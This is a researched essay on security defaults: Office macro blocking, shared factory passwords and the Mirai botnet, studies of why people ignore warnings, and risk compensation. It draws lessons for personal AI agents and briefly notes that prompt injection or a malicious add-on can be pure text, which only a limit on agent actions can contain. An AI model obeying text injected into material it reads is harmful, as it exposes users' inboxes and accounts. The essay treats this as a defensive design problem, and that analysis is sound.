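Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) reports that the use of both kinds of macro fell by about 66 percent between October 2021 and June 2022. Over the same period, campaigns using the main language fell from just under 70 a month to about 21, according to Computer Weekly (2022). Most of the decline came before the general release, so criminals were apparently reacting to Microsoft's announcements, which had begun with the older Excel macros in October 2021. The decline continued after the brief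 reversal. In early 2023, macros "barely made an appearance" in Proofpoint's data, according to CyberScoop (2023), and IBM (2024) also found that the move away from macros became clearer during 2023.

Criminals kept sending harmful files but changed the formats they used. The Record (2022) reported that between October 2021 and June 2022, campaigns using disk-image files rose by 150 percent and the use of Windows shortcut files rose by 1,675 percent, though the starting number for shortcut files must have been small. From December 2022, several groups turned to PDF attachments. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* attributes these changes largely to the new default and says that no single technique replaced macros as a dependable way to gain access.

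Trend Micro's *Email Threat Landscape Report* attributes a 32 percent drop in known malware files detected in email in 2022 to Microsoft's block. But the company, which also sells security software, found that detections of previously unknown malware rose from 2.5 million to more than 3.7 million. These companies counted what criminals sent, so their figures do not show how many people suffered an infection. The evidence is strong that the new default made one easy and reliable method much less attractive, but weaker that users became safer overall.

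The 2022 block still differed greatly from the earlier warnings. In TechTarget's *Microsoft disables VBA macros by default*, Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of software flaws, said that history had shown users will click on any warning dialog, a claim that experimenters have tested. With a warning, each recipient must also judge a file that a criminal has designed to look normal, and one wrong judgement is enough for an attack on an office to succeed. The block removed that decision for most people and made the few who needed the macro do some extra work.

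Developers of AI agents could copy only part of this solution. Office can block a macro and still display a document's text because the macro is a separate component, but a prompt injection or malicious add-on can be entirely text. The label on files from the internet is easier to copy, since a developer can restrict what an agent does after it reads outside material.

### The four dates

| | Office macros |
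|---|---|
| First public warning | December 1994, the date on McNamara's paper |
| Wide adoption | By 1997, when Microsoft Office took an estimated 89 percent of the revenue in its market |
| First major incident | 26 March 1999, when Melissa began to spread |
| Safer default setting | 27 July 2022, when the general release of the macro block resumed |

Concept came before Melissa and spread widely, but it did too little harm to count as a major incident. The end date of 2022 depends on what counts as protection. For years before then, Office had kept macros off until the user clicked to enable them, and anyone who considers that prompt a safer default would choose an earlier year. The number of macro campaigns in 2021 is a good reason to keep the later date.

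Microsoft moved faster after the worms because those changes disrupted its customers less. Few people would miss a web server they did not know they had, but offices that used macros could not work as before without them. Personal agents are more like macros, because their users want the same access that makes them dangerous.

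## Default passwords on connected devices, 2012 to 2024

The next weakness was a factory password that was identical on every camera, router or video recorder of the same model. Unlike macros, these shared passwords were something almost nobody needed, yet manufacturers kept shipping them for years after researchers had counted the devices at risk.

Connected devices, or the Internet of Things, are household and office products with a small computer and a network connection. Many have a settings page that the owner opens with a username and password. If outsiders can reach that page, anyone who looks up the factory password can log in to every unit whose owner has not changed it.

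### One password for every unit

A shared password saved manufacturers work because they could load the same software onto every unit and print one manual for all their customers. According to *RTFM* (2024), a study of the companies that supply software platforms for connected devices, giving each unit a separate password means the maker has to generate it at random, store it in the device, attach a label showing it, and make sure that a factory reset restores it.

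Some makers were already giving each unit a different password by 2010. Ang Cui and Salvatore Stolfo report in *A Quantitative Analysis of the Insecurity of Embedded Network Devices* that one video-conferencing unit used its serial number as its password. A serial number is a weak password because it may follow a pattern, but at least it differs from one unit to the next.

Buyers had no pressing reason to change the password either, because a camera records just as well with the factory password.

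### Early counts

An early scan by a Columbia University project found factory passwords on 45 percent of 2,729 Linksys routers in the United States that anyone could reach over the internet. Benton's *Scan of Internet Uncovers Thousands of Vulnerable Embedded Devices* quotes a 2009 warning from Stolfo, a computer scientist at Columbia, that such devices "will be owned and used by bot herders and other miscreants". A bot herder controls a botnet, which is a group of hijacked machines. At least one botnet of home routers with default passwords, psyb0t, had already appeared.

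In 2010 Cui and Stolfo published a much larger scan of 3.2 billion internet addresses. They found 3.9 million devices of the 73 types they were looking for, and 540,435 of them, or 13.8 percent, accepted the factory password. The true number was probably higher, because they tried only passwords that were easy to find in manuals or with a search engine.

| Type of device | Devices found | Share still on the factory password |
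|---|---|---|
| Business network equipment | 1,689,245 | 2.0% |
| Equipment issued by internet providers | 1,362,347 | 27.0% |
| Home network equipment | 445,147 | 7.7% |
| Printers and other office machines | 132,991 | 41.2% |
| Video-conferencing units | 43,349 | 55.4% |
| Cameras | 5,080 | 39.7% |

Modems and set-top boxes from internet providers made up 68 percent of the vulnerable devices, and two providers in Asia accounted for more than 300,000. Those companies managed the equipment centrally and could have changed the passwords themselves, so the figures don't fit the idea that careless households caused the problem. Business network equipment, which usually has a professional administrator, had the lowest rate in the table.

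Cui and Stolfo rechecked 102,896 vulnerable devices after four months and could still reach 54,429 of them, of which 96.75 percent still had the factory password. They may have missed some repairs, because some owners may have secured their devices by taking them off the open internet. Even so, administrators took only a week to patch a larger share of the machines infected by Code Red.

*Internet Census 2012*, a report by an anonymous group, describes a survey of the internet that the group ran in 2012 from about 420,000 devices without their owners' permission. The devices, which had factory passwords or none, became known as the Carna botnet. They were about a quarter of the unprotected devices the group found, of which it could identify 1.2 million individually. That count can't be verified because the group is anonymous, but it is close to the more than 1.1 million reported in Cui and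 Stolfo's *Reflections on the Engineering and Operation of a Large-Scale Embedded Device Vulnerability Scanner*.

The Carna group said it changed no passwords and made no permanent changes. It also found that a malicious botnet, Aidra, had reached some of the same devices first. To keep Aidra out, the group blocked remote logins on the devices it was using. Restarting a device undid the block.

### Mirai

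The attack that Stolfo had predicted came in 2016. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) reconstructs it from seven months of network records. Mirai, a worm-like program, appeared on 1 August and infected about 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours. The version whose code later became public got into devices by trying a list of 62 username and password pairs, many of them factory settings, so it didn't need an unknown software flaw or an owner who clicked on a malicious link or file.

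In September the botnet levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 devices. Most of those the researchers could identify were cameras, video recorders and home routers. The often-quoted peak of 600,000 came at the end of November, when a new version was also exploiting a flaw in home routers, so not all of those devices were infected through passwords. The researchers counted the machines active at the start of each hour, because counting IP addresses would have greatly exaggerated the botnet's size, as it did with Code Red. They saw Mirai's traffic come from 55.4 million addresses over the seven months.

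Mirai's operators used the devices for denial-of-service attacks, which send a target so much traffic that real visitors can't get through. Three targets made the botnet famous:

- **Krebs on Security.** On 21 September 2016, the journalist Brian Krebs's website received 623 gigabits of traffic per second, 35 times as much as in the average attack on the site since 2012.
- **OVH.** Attacks on this French hosting company began on 18 September. eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet* puts the traffic in the Krebs and OVH attacks at nearly 1,000 gigabits per second.
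- **Dyn.** This American company helped browsers turn website names into numerical addresses. When attackers overloaded it on 21 October, many people could not reach Amazon, Netflix, PayPal or Twitter.

Antonakakis and colleagues concluded that the attacker had probably blocked those websites by accident. They noticed that the addresses under attack at Dyn all belonged to Sony's PlayStation service, and that the same botnet was attacking other gaming companies that day. Machines outside the Mirai botnet may also have taken part, since only 71 percent of a sample of about 107,000 attacking addresses matched known Mirai devices, compared with 96 percent for the Krebs attack.

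Mirai's author published its source code on 30 September, three weeks before the attack on Dyn. Rival operators soon adapted it, adding passwords and new ways to infect devices, and some operators attacked each other. The researchers found 33 groups of control servers that shared no equipment. The group behind the Dyn attack was different from the one that had attacked Krebs and OVH. Between late September and the end of February, the researchers recorded 15,194 attacks on 5,046 targets, including a Liberian phone company, Minecraft servers and a Russian cooking blog.

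The Mirai botnet shrank to about 100,000 devices by the end of February 2017, probably with little help from the devices' owners. Deutsche Telekom customers lost service in November 2016 when Mirai attacked their routers, and the company quickly repaired the routers through automatic updates. The number of infected devices on Telefónica Colombia's network fell by 98.5 percent, which the researchers took as a sign that some network operators had intervened.

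### Why nobody paid for a better password

Owners had few signs that a device was infected. Most infected devices sent an estimated 250 bytes per second or less while searching for other devices to infect, far too little to slow a home connection, although an attack would have used more. Restarting a device removed Mirai, but it could be reinfected because its password had not changed. Nobody else could easily warn the owner, since no public record shows who owns a camera and manufacturers often had no way to contact their customers.

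Mirai's victims were usually strangers to the owners of the infected devices and in another country. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam had about two-fifths of the infected devices, while half of the targets were in the United States. Slammer had cut off many of the organisations that failed to patch, but with Mirai more of the harm fell on people other than the devices' owners.

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, had explained the problem in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001). He argued that security often fails because the people who could protect a system don't suffer when it fails. Anderson borrowed an example from the economist Hal Varian, who thought people might spend $100 on software to protect their own computers but not even $1 to stop those computers from attacking Amazon or Microsoft.

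Anderson also drew on George Akerlof's theory of the used-car market. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one won't pay extra for the good one, so its owner has little reason to sell. The same thing can happen with cameras. Suppose a unique password adds $1 to the cost of a $40 camera, and buyers would pay $2 for it. If they can't tell which cameras have one, a rival can leave it out, print "secure" on the box anyway and charge less. *Large-Scale (Semi-)Automated Security Assessment of Consumer IoT Devices* (2025) concludes that manufacturers still have "hardly any incentive" to invest in safer devices.

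Even people who have the device in front of them find its security hard to judge. In *Am I Just Dumb?*, Van Harten, Hernández Gañán and colleagues (2026) gave 28 people in the Netherlands two pieces of official advice, one of which was to change the default password. Each person tried to follow the advice on three of six bestselling devices, for a total of 84 attempts. The researchers had found no shared factory password on any of the six.

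In 50 of the attempts, participants reached the password for their online account with the manufacturer instead of the device's own password, and in 49 of those they believed they had followed the advice. In 33 they found no password setting. The remaining attempt reached the device password, but it was already unique to that unit. The researchers had told everyone that a setting might not apply, yet no one concluded that the advice didn't apply to the device. Half of the participants blamed themselves for their difficulties, and the paper's title comes from one of them.

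The study is small, and it can't show how well people would do with a device that did have a shared password. But it does show that an owner may be unable to find out whether a device has one, and a shopper who can't open the box has even less information.

Buyers' ignorance is only part of the explanation. Internet providers bought modems by the thousand and had engineers who could test them. Their failure fits the other half of Anderson's argument better, because an attack launched from a customer's modem mainly harmed someone other than the provider.

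### Laws against shared passwords

California acted first with SB-327, which the governor signed in September 2018 and which took effect on 1 January 2020. The law requires connected devices to have "reasonable" security features. If people can log in to a device from outside its local network, the maker can meet this requirement by giving each unit its own password or by making the user choose a new one before first use. Only the state's attorney general and certain local government lawyers can enforce the law, so owners can't sue under it.

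Britain began with a voluntary code in 2018, and a European industry standard followed. *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a report for the government's technology department, DSIT, calls the resulting legislation the world's first, although California legislated earlier. Since 29 April 2024, manufacturers selling to British consumers have had to avoid universal default and easily guessable passwords, publish a contact for reporting security problems, and say how long they will provide updates. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover.

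Enforcement relies heavily on trust because manufacturers declare their own compliance. InterTradeIreland's *Understanding the UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act* notes that nobody else has to test the product. According to the government's guidance for businesses, *Regulations*, the response to violations will be "pragmatic and proportionate".

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers far more products, including software, but most of it does not yet apply. It entered into force on 10 December 2024. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*). Most other duties start on 11 December 2027 (Jones Day, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). Products already on the market by then will mostly be exempt from those duties unless someone substantially modifies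 them (Addleshaw Goddard, *CRA reporting obligations*). The act requires a secure default configuration and protection against unauthorised access, but it doesn't mention passwords.

### Did the laws change products?

There is little evidence on how widely manufacturers complied with the British password rule. DSIT's researchers surveyed manufacturers shortly before the law took effect, and 17 of 33 said that all their products already met the rule. A separate check of public information on 70 companies found that 32 complied at least partly. Both figures may be too high or too low, since fewer than a tenth of the 394 manufacturers identified took part in the survey, and some refused for fear of exposing their failings.

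Manufacturers and trade representatives also told the researchers that most of the requirements were straightforward, except the one on update periods. If so, makers could have dropped shared passwords much earlier but lacked a reason to.

No comparable survey from after April 2024 shows what the law achieved. SafeShark, a product-testing company, said that 92 of 124 products had failed the British requirements, according to Vigilance Security Magazine's *SafeShark exposes alarming non-compliance rates in connected consumer devices*. But the failures it details concern missing information, not passwords, and SafeShark sells the tests that would fix them. The regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards, has published little to settle the question. It groups its enforcement actions from October 2025 onwards under construction products and product safety, with no heading for connected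 devices. In August 2026 the government was still asking businesses how the law was working, according to TechWorks' *UK DDCMS* (2026).

Shared passwords seem to have become rare on popular new devices. Van Harten and colleagues found none on the six bestsellers they studied, and they cite an earlier study of 170 devices' manuals in which only 4.7 percent mentioned a default password. The six devices came from the Dutch market, where the British law doesn't apply and the European product rules had not yet taken effect. Manufacturers may have changed their products worldwide to comply with Californian or British law. They may also have made default passwords unnecessary by moving device settings into phone apps with online accounts. The evidence isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

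### The four dates

| | Default passwords |
|---|---|
| First public warning | By October 2009, when the press reported Stolfo's prediction |
| Wide adoption | By 2010 for routers and set-top boxes, later for home cameras |
| First major incident | 21 October 2016, when the attack on Dyn disrupted major websites |
| Safer default setting | 29 April 2024, when Britain's ban took effect |

The end date of 2024 is the least certain. Some manufacturers had switched to unique passwords long before, and an end date based on the first legal requirement would be January 2020, when California's took effect. Neither law fixed devices people already owned, so old cameras and recorders can keep their shared passwords until someone changes them or throws the devices away.

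Users of personal agents have more reason to be careful than camera owners did, because the email and bank accounts at risk are their own. Some of the harm would still fall on other people, since an inbox contains what friends, clients and colleagues wrote in confidence, and none of them agreed to let an agent read it.

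## Why people click through security warnings

People heed some security warnings nine times in ten and others less than a third of the time, so Dustin Childs's remark that users will click on any warning dialog is too sweeping. Researchers have spent two decades working out why some warnings are more effective than others.

### Certificate warnings in the laboratory

Much of the early research concerned certificates, the files that websites use to prove their identity. When a browser can't verify a certificate, an attacker may be intercepting the connection, but more often the site's owner has let the certificate expire or set it up incorrectly. The browser usually can't tell which has happened, so it asks the user whether to continue.

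*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reviews the first experiments on security warnings. In 2006, Dhamija and colleagues asked 22 people to tell real websites from fakes. When a certificate warning appeared, 15 of them quickly clicked through without reading it, although they knew to look for signs of danger. Only one participant could later recall what the warning was about.

Sunshine and colleagues ran a larger study in 2009. They surveyed 409 people online, and fewer than half said they would continue to a site after seeing a certificate warning. The researchers then had 100 people in a laboratory look up information on their bank's website and a university library's, and a far larger share continued past the warnings.

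| Browser | Continued to the bank | Continued to the library |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 2 | 90% | 95% |
| Internet Explorer 7 | 90% | 100% |
| Firefox 3 | 55% | 60% |

Firefox 3 had replaced a small warning dialog with a full page that took several steps to get past. The new design seems to have had a large effect on whether people continued. They were almost as willing to continue to their bank's site as to a library's, so the type of site mattered little.

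These rates are probably higher than they would be outside the laboratory. Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the experiment with a more representative sample, and 80 percent of those using Firefox clicked through the warning to their bank's site. But more than 40 percent of the participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In a 2007 experiment by Schechter and colleagues, 53 percent of 57 people clicked through a certificate warning, but only 36 percent of those using their own bank passwords did.

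### What happened in ordinary browsing

Akhawe and Felt avoided this problem by using data that Firefox and Chrome users had agreed to share with the browsers' makers. The data covered 25,405,944 warnings, nearly all from May and June 2013. The warnings were about certificates, malware (harmful software), and phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords.

| Warning | Firefox users who continued | Chrome users who continued |
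|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The malware and phishing warnings came from a list of dangerous sites, which contained very few mistakes, while certificate warnings were often false alarms. Akhawe and Felt cite an estimate that configuration errors triggered certificate warnings on a fifth of the thousand most popular sites with encrypted connections. People ignored certificate warnings more often, as they would if they had learned which warnings to trust.

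The gap between the two browsers' certificate warnings is harder to interpret. Firefox saved a user's decision to trust a site, whereas Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Suppose someone leaves one suspect site but visits a second one nine times despite its warning. Firefox would record one warning heeded and one ignored, a click-through rate of 50 percent, while Chrome would record 90 percent for the same behaviour. Chrome also blocked some important sites, such as PayPal, without letting users continue, which could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

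Extra clicks did little to change people's minds. Chrome required two clicks to get past a malware or phishing warning and Firefox required one, yet Chrome users continued more often. About 85 percent of people who reached Firefox's final certificate dialog confirmed their choice. Akhawe and Felt suggest that users decide once, when they see the warning, and then click as many times as necessary. People also rarely looked for more information, opening Chrome's explanation of a certificate warning only 1.6 percent of the time.

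The records also contain a clue about early adopters, because they include people who use test versions of a browser, which change daily and are meant for advanced users. These users continued past 54.8 percent of Chrome's malware warnings, more than twice the rate for the standard version, and 25.9 percent of Firefox's phishing warnings, nearly three times the standard rate. Akhawe and Felt suggest that skilled users may feel safer, be more curious about blocked sites or find warnings patronising. However, users of Firefox's test version were no more likely than others to ignore its malware warning, and the researchers did not check whether people using test versions had more technical skill.

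### Permissions on Android phones

Granting a phone permission is more like giving an AI agent access than clicking through a browser warning is, because the permission determines what a program can reach from then on. In 2011, Android listed an app's permissions on the last screen before installation, and the user could accept all of them or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues studied that screen in *Android Permissions* (2012), using an online survey of 308 users and interviews with 25 others.

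In the survey, 17.5 percent of respondents said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app. The researchers then watched interviewees install apps on their own phones, without revealing an interest in security. Of the 24 people they could assess, four looked at the permissions, ten knew about the list but didn't look, and ten had never noticed it. Three of those who knew about it said they used to read it but had stopped. About 90 percent of apps showed the permissions screen, so they had seen it often.

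People who read the list did not always understand it. Only 8 of 302 people answered three multiple-choice questions about permissions correctly. The marking was strict, since an answer had to include every correct option and no wrong ones, but people also did poorly in interviews. Nine of 25 correctly said whether a familiar app could send text messages without their knowledge, which is no better than guessing. One who was wrong had some experience of programming for Android but did not know whether sending texts needed a separate permission. To know what an app couldn't do, a user had to know which of Android's 134 permissions it lacked.

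Five interviewees described specific apps they had rejected because of their permissions, although two of the five understood permissions very poorly. Most interviewees read other users' reviews before installing an app. Felt and colleagues therefore thought a few experts might protect everyone else by complaining publicly about excessive permissions. That would work less well for a product whose experts are enthusiastic about granting access.

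### Paying people to take the risk

In *It's All About The Benjamins*, Christin, Egelman and colleagues (2011) tested how much people would have to gain before they ignored well-known advice. In September 2010, they advertised a task on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, that required workers to download a program and run it for an hour without being told what it did. The program was harmless, but the workers had no way of knowing that. The researchers raised the payment each week and allowed each person to take part only once.

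| Payment | People who viewed the task | Share who ran the program |
|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 291 | 22% |
| $0.05 | 272 | 22% |
| $0.10 | 363 | 20% |
| $0.50 | 823 | 36% |
| $1.00 | 1,105 | 43% |

In half of the downloads, the program made newer editions of Windows ask whether to give it administrator access, which would let it change almost anything on the computer. This prompt did not significantly affect how many people ran the program. At least 17 of the 965 people who ran it did so inside a virtual machine, a kind of sandbox, though some may have needed one just to run Windows.

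Ignorance explains only part of this. About 70 percent of the 513 people who completed a later survey knew that running unknown programs was dangerous. Participants paid 50 cents or more rated the danger higher, on average, than those paid 10 cents or less. Higher pay apparently attracted people who understood the risk and would not have taken it for a few cents.

Participants had some weak reasons to trust the task. A consent form described it as university research, and workers on discussion forums called it legitimate because it paid on time and their antivirus software had not flagged it. People who used Mechanical Turk to earn money may also have been more willing to accept the offer than most computer users. The experiment shows that people can accept a danger they recognise in return for a small, immediate reward, but the amounts participants accepted are a poor guide to what other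 people would accept. A personal agent gives its users a larger reward every day.

### How quickly attention fades

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a signal that is repeated without consequence. It is hard to observe directly, so researchers at Brigham Young University and their colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which detects changes in blood flow that accompany brain activity. According to the summary of an early study, reproduced in Schneier's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*, activity in the parts of the brain that process vision fell sharply when people saw a warning for the second time and kept falling with further viewings.

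A single session in a scanner might exaggerate habituation, because people normally see warnings hours or days apart. In *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) therefore tested participants on five days and also tracked their eye movements. Habituation persisted through the week, but warnings whose appearance changed with each viewing held people's attention better throughout.

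These measurements show what people look at, but someone can look at a warning and still ignore it. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) added a three-week field experiment in which participants downloaded Android apps with permission warnings. People heeded the warnings much less often as the weeks passed, but the decline was slower for those whose warnings changed in appearance. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018) reports that such changes led people to heed warnings 20 percent more of the time.

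Varying a warning's design does not make it more accurate, though. If most warnings are false alarms, holding people's attention for longer wastes more of their time. Temple University's account of this research (2017) points out that habituation isn't necessarily bad, since the brain has no reason to devote its full resources to everything.

### Herley's case for ignoring advice

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, went further and argued that ignoring most security advice is sensible. The argument of Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, has four premises:

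1. Everyone who follows a piece of advice pays for it in time, often daily.
2. In any year, only a small share of users suffer the harm it is meant to prevent.
3. Those who do suffer it usually lose little. Banks refunded most stolen money, and US rules limited a customer's liability to $50 if the customer reported the loss within two days.
4. Advice removes only part of the risk. A strong password, for example, gives no protection against a program that records what the user types.

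Advice is therefore worth following only if

cost of following it < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

Herley compared the time people would spend checking web addresses for signs of phishing with the time it would save them. About 0.37 percent of users fell victim each year, and Herley assumed that each victim spent ten hours sorting out the consequences. Even if checking addresses prevented every attack, it would save an average of only 2.22 minutes per user a year. Checking for a minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, about 164 times as long. To break even, users could spend no more than 0.36 seconds a day on it.

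Herley knew of no evidence that a certificate warning had ever saved a user from harm. Phishing sites almost never used certificates, so they did not trigger the warning, and Herley concluded that practically all certificate warnings were false alarms.

Herley believed that much security advice had some benefit, and did not recommend that users ignore it. Herley wanted to persuade security experts to take into account the time their advice demands of users, to give less of it, and to withdraw what was out of date. The advice to change the default password is an example, because doing so served no purpose on the devices in the 2026 Dutch study.

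### Where the argument is weaker

Herley's calculation includes losses to users and banks, but not harm to strangers, such as the damage from the Mirai attacks. Ignoring security advice can therefore be rational for a device's owner but harmful overall.

Averages also hide rare, large losses. Suppose one user in a thousand loses $20,000 a year. The average loss is $20, which at Herley's value of $14.50 an hour would justify about 83 minutes of precaution a year. Many people would spend more time than that to avoid a small chance of losing $20,000, just as they pay more for insurance than they expect to get back. Herley's third premise is also weaker for personal agents than for online banking, because a bank can refund stolen money but nobody can make a leaked inbox private again.

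The calculation requires knowing how often the harm occurs, and Herley admitted that nobody knew this for most attacks. A new product has no record of past harm. A low rate of past harm can also be misleading when the protection itself keeps the rate low. According to Herley, criminals avoided certificates because a faulty one would trigger a warning. The warnings may therefore have deterred attacks even if they never caught one.

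Some advice easily passes Herley's test. A browser's malware warning takes a few seconds, appears only when someone is about to visit a site listed as dangerous, and is almost always right. Herley expected advice to do better when it was aimed at people in immediate danger than when it was given to everyone.

Finally, Herley's argument may explain why people lose little by ignoring a warning, but it doesn't establish that this is why they ignore it. The ten Android users who had never noticed the permissions screen, for example, were not weighing the effort of reading it against the benefit.

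### The compliance budget

Even advice that passes Herley's test competes with other demands. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security rules. The employees considered the burden a rule would place on them and what they and the company would gain from it. According to the paper, people comply up to a point, after which their compliance declines. It compares this limited willingness to a financial budget, which managers should spend where it matters most.

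Suppose an employee will put up with ten minutes of security work a day, and existing rules already take nine. If a new rule takes three minutes, the employee will skip something, possibly a more important rule. Habituation, by contrast, weakens the response to one repeated signal. An employee can use up the ten-minute budget even if every demand is new and gets their full attention.

Seventeen interviews can't show how large anyone's budget is, or whether people have a single budget for all security tasks. But *Comply or die is dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013) found a similar conflict between security and productive work in interviews with 126 employees. The budget idea would also explain why the OpenClaw users on Reddit minded repeated requests more than limits set once, since only the requests kept using up the budget.

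### What makes a warning effective

The most consistent finding is that people pay less attention to warnings they see often. Attention fell with repetition in the scanner and in the three-week field experiment, and some Android users stopped reading a screen that nearly every app displayed. In Chrome, the most common certificate error also had the highest click-through rate, 81.8 percent, versus 57.4 percent for expired certificates. About half of the responses to the common error came within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt recommend that designers estimate how often a new warning will appear before adding it.

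False alarms worsen the effect of repeated warnings because people learn that nothing bad happens when they continue. Removing the cause of the false alarms, rather than rewording the warning, can solve this. Akhawe and Felt calculated that a different way of verifying certificates would eliminate 38 to 56 percent of certificate warnings.

A warning also needs to offer the user an alternative. Herley cites a 1994 review by Stewart and Martin, which concluded that an effective warning must explain the risk clearly and give simple instructions for avoiding it. Someone who sees a malware warning can often find the same information on another site. An Android user who disliked one permission had to give up the whole app, and an office worker who refused a macro might not be able to use the document. This difference may be one reason malware warnings worked better, but none of these experiments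 varied only the alternative.

Asking for permission at a different time doesn't help much. Android asked at installation because its designers feared that frequent prompts during use would train people to click "OK", but most users dismissed the installation screen too. Felt and colleagues pointed instead to designs that treat an ordinary action as permission. Pressing a camera button, for example, gives the app access to the camera for that photograph. This is harder to do for a personal agent that works when its user isn't there to press anything.

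## Risk compensation and the evidence for it

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a protection makes an activity safer, or makes it feel safer. People who do this still care about the danger. *Give PrEP a chance*, an article about drugs that prevent HIV infection, contrasts risk compensation with disinhibition, in which people stop holding back, as some do when drunk. Much of the research concerns driving, because governments have counted road deaths for decades.

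### Peltzman, Wilde and Adams

In the 1960s, the US government began to require safety features in new cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes, stronger windscreens and energy-absorbing steering columns. Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, used accident rates from before the rules to project how many people would have died without them. He concluded in 1975 that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate", as quoted in the Fraser Institute's book chapter *Regulation* (2023). The burden of accidents had apparently shifted from drivers to pedestrians, and accidents that damaged only property had increased.

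Peltzman argued that drivers trade safety against other things they want, such as speed. A safer car makes speed less dangerous, so they drive faster. Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006), a Belgian road safety research centre, points out that this theory doesn't predict how much faster. Drivers might give up a little of their new safety or all of it. The abstract of Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, puts the case more mildly, describing the evidence as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

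Gerald Wilde, a psychologist at Queen's University in Canada, made a stronger claim, known as risk homeostasis. In his theory, people have a target level of risk, like a thermostat setting, and change their behaviour until the risk they perceive matches it. Under this theory, better brakes or wider roads can't reduce accidents for long unless the target also changes, which Wilde proposed achieving through measures such as rewarding drivers who avoid crashes. Supporters often cite Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply at first, but accident rates returned to their earlier level within about a year as drivers got used to the change.

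John Adams, a geographer at University College London, also used the image of a thermostat, but his had no single setting that would let anyone calculate the result in advance. In *Risk* (1995), he argued that people differ in their willingness to take risks and that their culture affects which dangers and rewards they notice. He was particularly concerned with who gets hurt. A seat belt protects the driver, but if the driver speeds up, pedestrians bear part of the risk, which makes the extra speed an externality.

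### How much compensation cancels a protection

Whether a protection reduces harm depends on how much extra risk people take in response. The calculation starts from

expected loss = hazard × exposure × damage

Suppose someone keeps $1,000 worth of tools in a shed that has a 2 percent chance of a burglary each year, and burglars would take everything. The hazard is 2 percent, the exposure is $1,000 and the damage is 100 percent of the contents, so the expected loss is $20 a year. A better lock cuts the hazard to 1 percent. If the owner changes nothing else, the expected loss falls to $10 a year, but the owner may now keep more tools there.

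The elasticity, *e*, measures how strongly exposure responds to a reduction in the hazard. Halving the hazard multiplies exposure by 2ᵉ, and therefore the expected loss by 2ᵉ ÷ 2.

| Elasticity | Tools in the shed | Expected loss per year | Compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $10 | 0.5 times |
| 0.5 | $1,414 | $14 | 0.71 times |
| 1 | $2,000 | $20 | The same |
| 2 | $4,000 | $40 | 2 times |

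Wilde's theory requires an elasticity of 1 in the long run. Peltzman's theory allows smaller values, although his 1975 estimate for road deaths implies a value close to 1. Adams would expect the elasticity to vary from person to person. It could also be negative if putting on a seat belt reminds a driver that roads are dangerous.

Even with an elasticity of 1, the lock still helps its owner, who can store twice as many tools at the same expected loss. Drivers who use better brakes to arrive sooner also benefit, but the pedestrians they endanger gain nothing from the faster trips.

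The figures in the table apply only if the lock works. If it only looks stronger, the hazard stays at 2 percent. An owner with an elasticity of 1 who believes the hazard has halved will store $2,000 worth of tools, and the expected loss will double to $40.

Painted pedestrian crossings may have had a similar effect. In San Diego, Herms compared 400 painted crossings with 400 unpainted ones over five years. Vehicles hit about twice as many pedestrians at the painted ones, relative to the number of people crossing. A later study of 2,000 sites in 30 American cities found no significant difference on two-lane roads, but more collisions at painted crossings on busy multi-lane roads. One possible reason is that pedestrians at a painted crossing stop looking for other cars once the first has stopped for them.

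### Seat-belt laws

Pedestrians and cyclists don't wear seat belts, so a seat-belt law can affect their safety only by changing how other people drive. Researchers have therefore looked for an increase in pedestrian and cyclist deaths after such laws took effect.

Some studies of Britain's seat belt law found signs of risk compensation, in the form of greater harm to pedestrians and cyclists. Britain made seat belts compulsory on 31 January 1983, and Harvey and Durbin estimated that casualties among car drivers fell by 23 percent, while deaths rose by 7.8 percent among pedestrians and 13.4 percent among cyclists. They could not rule out other causes. Adams compared vehicles covered by the law with exempt vehicles and found that a higher proportion of the covered vehicles' crashes with pedestrians and cyclists were fatal. When Shannon and Szatmari adjusted for the distance each kind of vehicle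 travelled, part of the increase disappeared. Dulisse then criticised both analyses and estimated that injuries to pedestrians and cyclists had risen by 7 to 13 percent.

Cohen and Einav had better data in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*. They measured seat-belt use across the United States from 1983 to 1997, when nearly every state introduced a seat-belt law. In a simple comparison, deaths outside the car were higher where more people wore belts, as Peltzman's theory predicts. But deaths inside the car were higher too. Belts are unlikely to have caused those extra deaths, and it is more likely that people wear belts more when driving is dangerous.

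To avoid this problem, Cohen and Einav allowed for lasting differences between states and used the laws to isolate changes in belt use. They found that each additional percentage point of belt use saved about 136 lives a year and had no statistically significant effect on deaths outside the car.

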